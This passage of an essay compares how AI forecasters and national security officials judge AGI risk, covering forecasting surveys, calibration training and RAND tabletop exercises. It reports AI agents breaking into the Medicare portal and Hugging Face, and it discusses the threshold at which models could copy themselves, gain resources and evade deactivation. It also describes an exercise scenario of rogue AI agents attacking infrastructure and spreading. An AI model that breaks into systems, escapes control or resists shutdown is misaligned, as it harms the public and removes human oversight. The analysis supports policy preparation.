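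The groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40 percent for the concerned group. But they disagreed enormously about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

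Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to more basic differences. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. They also put more trust in arguments with several theoretical steps, while the skeptics wanted to see real examples of dangerous behavior.

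Two readers of the institute's summary disagreed about the concerned group's reliance on long arguments. One thought the group had no choice, because someone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while a skeptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. The other accepted this but thought it was no excuse, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people with excellent forecasting records. The second reader's argument would be stronger if those records included predictions about powerful new technologies. Most evidence about good forecasters comes from political questions that close within two years, and the superforecasters' date for the mathematics medal was ten years too late.

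### Whether the crux has arrived

The question about dangerous abilities is whether METR or a similar group will conclude, by the end of 2030, that leading models operating in the wild can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively and evade deactivation. OpenAI's agents came uncomfortably close to parts of this in 2026, when they broke into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face. Neither break-in would settle the question by itself, because an agent that can enter a computer system may not be able to keep itself running there while people try to remove it. The question also requires an evaluator's conclusion about all three abilities, not just a company's report of an incident.

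The study ended in May 2023, so it can't show whether any of the 22 have changed their minds since. But it recorded how they expected to react to new evidence, which makes a follow-up unusually informative. If evaluators announced a positive finding and the skeptics stayed at 0.1 percent, the skeptics would be ignoring evidence they had said should move them to 1 percent.

Progress in mathematics is a simpler case. The skeptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel problems by 2030 than the concerned group did, but said that such a success would barely change their view of the risk. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found. By the skeptics' own account, this should leave their median estimate of the risk at about 0.12 percent. Forecasters who expect each new achievement to win over their critics may be offering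 evidence for something the critics already accept.

### Training in judging probabilities

Officials can also learn to judge probabilities better without learning anything about AI. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman (2025) analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials were students at four institutions in Canada, Europe and the United States, and many were officers on their way to becoming colonels. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and some were forecasts.

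The officials were far too confident. When they gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true about 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score, the measure of squared error used in the IARPA tournament, was 0.280. Someone who answered 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.250, better than 68 percent of the officials.

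Overconfidence like this can cancel out real knowledge. If an official gives a 90 percent probability to each of a hundred statements and 57 of them are true, the average squared error is 0.354. Giving each statement 57 percent would have lowered the error to 0.245, even if the official knew nothing more.

Friedman randomly chose some officials to read a short explanation before they made their estimates. It included a graph of earlier participants' results and explained that they had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not see it, a reduction in error of about 6 percent. They still did worse than someone who always said 50 percent, but the gap was about two-fifths smaller. Greater caution accounted for 91 percent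 of the improvement.

Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect would last a week. The Good Judgment Project followed its volunteers for longer and found that a one-hour course durably improved their forecasts. The officials in Friedman's study also answered quickly, without colleagues or documents. Mandel and Barnes studied Canadian intelligence analysts who had both, and found that their main fault was too little confidence.

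This correction does not carry over to AGI, although applying it would bring the two groups closer together by lowering Kokotajlo's 70 percent chance of catastrophe and raising the low estimates of IST's respondents. It comes from a particular set of questions, many with two plausible answers, such as whether ISIS or Boko Haram had killed more civilians since 2010. On those questions, statements to which officials gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. A permanent loss of control of AI is a different sort of question, so this result does not show that a disaster they consider 10 percent likely has a one-in-three chance.

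Friedman asked half of the officials for the probability that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half for the probability of the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but they added up to 110. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. IST asked only for the probability that AI would operate outside human control. If it had also asked some respondents for the probability that AI would stay under control, the two answers might well have added up to more than 100 percent. The same caution applies to forecasters whose work involves imagining how AI could escape.

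Calibration training depends on feedback, which the most important questions about AGI won't provide until it is too late to practice. Analysts and forecasters could both practice on shorter-term questions, such as whether a model will pass a particular test within six months. They would learn whether they are overconfident about AI progress, but not whether a superintelligence would be hostile.

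### Simulated crises

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give people some experience of the decisions that officials might face. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to Girven, who works on the exercises. That is about 13 or 14 players per session on average. RAND now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a session works. Participants need no preparation for their cabinet roles. A facilitator plays the national security advisor, an expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what the government should do. Then the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they must decide again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first response.

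In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, a cyberattack on cars, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Participants found that their best responses to different culprits conflicted. They wanted to prepare for a possible move against Taiwan if China was responsible, but they needed China's help to lock down networks worldwide if it was a rogue AI. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading. They then wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and how to communicate with it, questions that AI-safety researchers have studied for years. They also asked for backup communications and plans to shut down particular machines, practical details that forecasters' scenarios often skip.

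Current or former officials filled about a third of the 50 places in the four sessions, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the rest. Although the sessions mixed backgrounds, a typical participant was an analyst playing the role of a cabinet member.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions that used a different crisis. American intelligence learns that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

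Players' recommendations depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's program or speed up the American one. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted faster and more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players also disagreed about how much time was left, partly because they defined AGI differently.

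The same disagreement divides the published scenarios. In the exercise, it emerged within two hours among players who had heard the same briefing and represented the same government. The exercise could not test whether China would really gain a lasting advantage, so players had little reason to abandon the views they came with.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 participants responded to a scenario where the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance, which would be useful whether or not AGI arrives. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe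 developed these sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, so AI-safety specialists helped decide what situations the officials would face.

AI-safety groups run exercises too, but the best-documented effect is on the forecasters themselves. In the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*, players who behaved unexpectedly could show Kokotajlo and colleagues where a plot was implausible. That doesn't show whether the players' own views changed.

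RAND built its exercises to find out what information and plans the government would need, so its notetakers record discussions rather than changes in belief. Organizers could measure those changes fairly easily by asking everyone for the same few probabilities before the session, just afterward and six months later, and by randomly assigning some groups to a scenario without a rogue AI. Seven hundred players split equally between two scenarios would be enough to detect an average difference of about six or seven percentage points, even if their estimates varied as widely as those of IST's respondents.

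### People who change jobs

Some people learn the other field by working in it. Jason Matheny did research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extinction risks, and later directed IARPA, the agency that ran the forecasting tournament for intelligence analysts. He became president of RAND in 2022, and RAND started its work on the geopolitics of AGI the next year. In 2024 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. That year Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board.

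Moves like these can change what an organization studies. It is much harder to tell whether they change what anyone believes, because the people who make them are rarely typical of the field they leave. Matheny was interested in extinction risks long before he went to RAND, and the Horizon fellows in Washington presumably cared about AI policy before they applied.

Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, now addresses AI-safety audiences, but his advice would still suit a defense think tank. One person's case is only slight evidence that professional training continues to shape people's thinking after they change fields. A better test would compare many people's anonymous estimates before and after such a move.

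### How exchange can go wrong

People who learn from another field can also pick up its mistakes. Officials who read only the forecasters might plan for a single date that turns out to be wrong, and forecasters who spend a lot of time with officials might come to treat a race with China as inevitable. Exercises carry a particular risk because acting out an event makes it easy to imagine, and people tend to overrate the probability of such events. A player who spends an afternoon fighting rogue AI agents might consider them more likely, even though a RAND team invented them for the exercise.

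Jeffrey Friedman recommends comparing several explanations instead of asking how likely one of them is. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes for nuclear centrifuges, when the tubes were for conventional rockets. The first half of "Robot Insurgency" is good practice in avoiding this mistake, since players have to compare China, terrorists and a rogue AI as possible explanations. Players learn the answer in the second half, but in a real crisis they might not learn it for months.

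Exchanging expertise can also make agreement less informative. Suppose an analyst and a forecaster each estimate the date of AGI with a typical error of ten years. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a typical error of about seven years. If the analyst has adopted the forecaster's model, the average is no better than either estimate alone, even though the agreement looks like confirmation. Many of IST's respondents may well have read the AI Futures Project's forecasts, so the similarity of their dates should count for less than if they had reached them independently.

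The most serious risk is that officials will depend on the companies they need to check. In "Two Moonshots", a company said it had built AGI and asked for help, and the players had to judge whether it had. In "Robot Insurgency", many players pointed out that most AI talent is in the private sector, so the government might need partnerships with AI companies to analyze a dangerous model quickly. A company's engineers may be the only people who understand its system well enough to explain it, and they may also own shares in the company.

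Some of the players in "Two Moonshots" wanted to give AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data to speed up their work. The government would then be supplying data to the same companies whose claims it was judging. Independent evaluators like those now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could give officials a second opinion, if they know enough to ask for one before the crisis starts.
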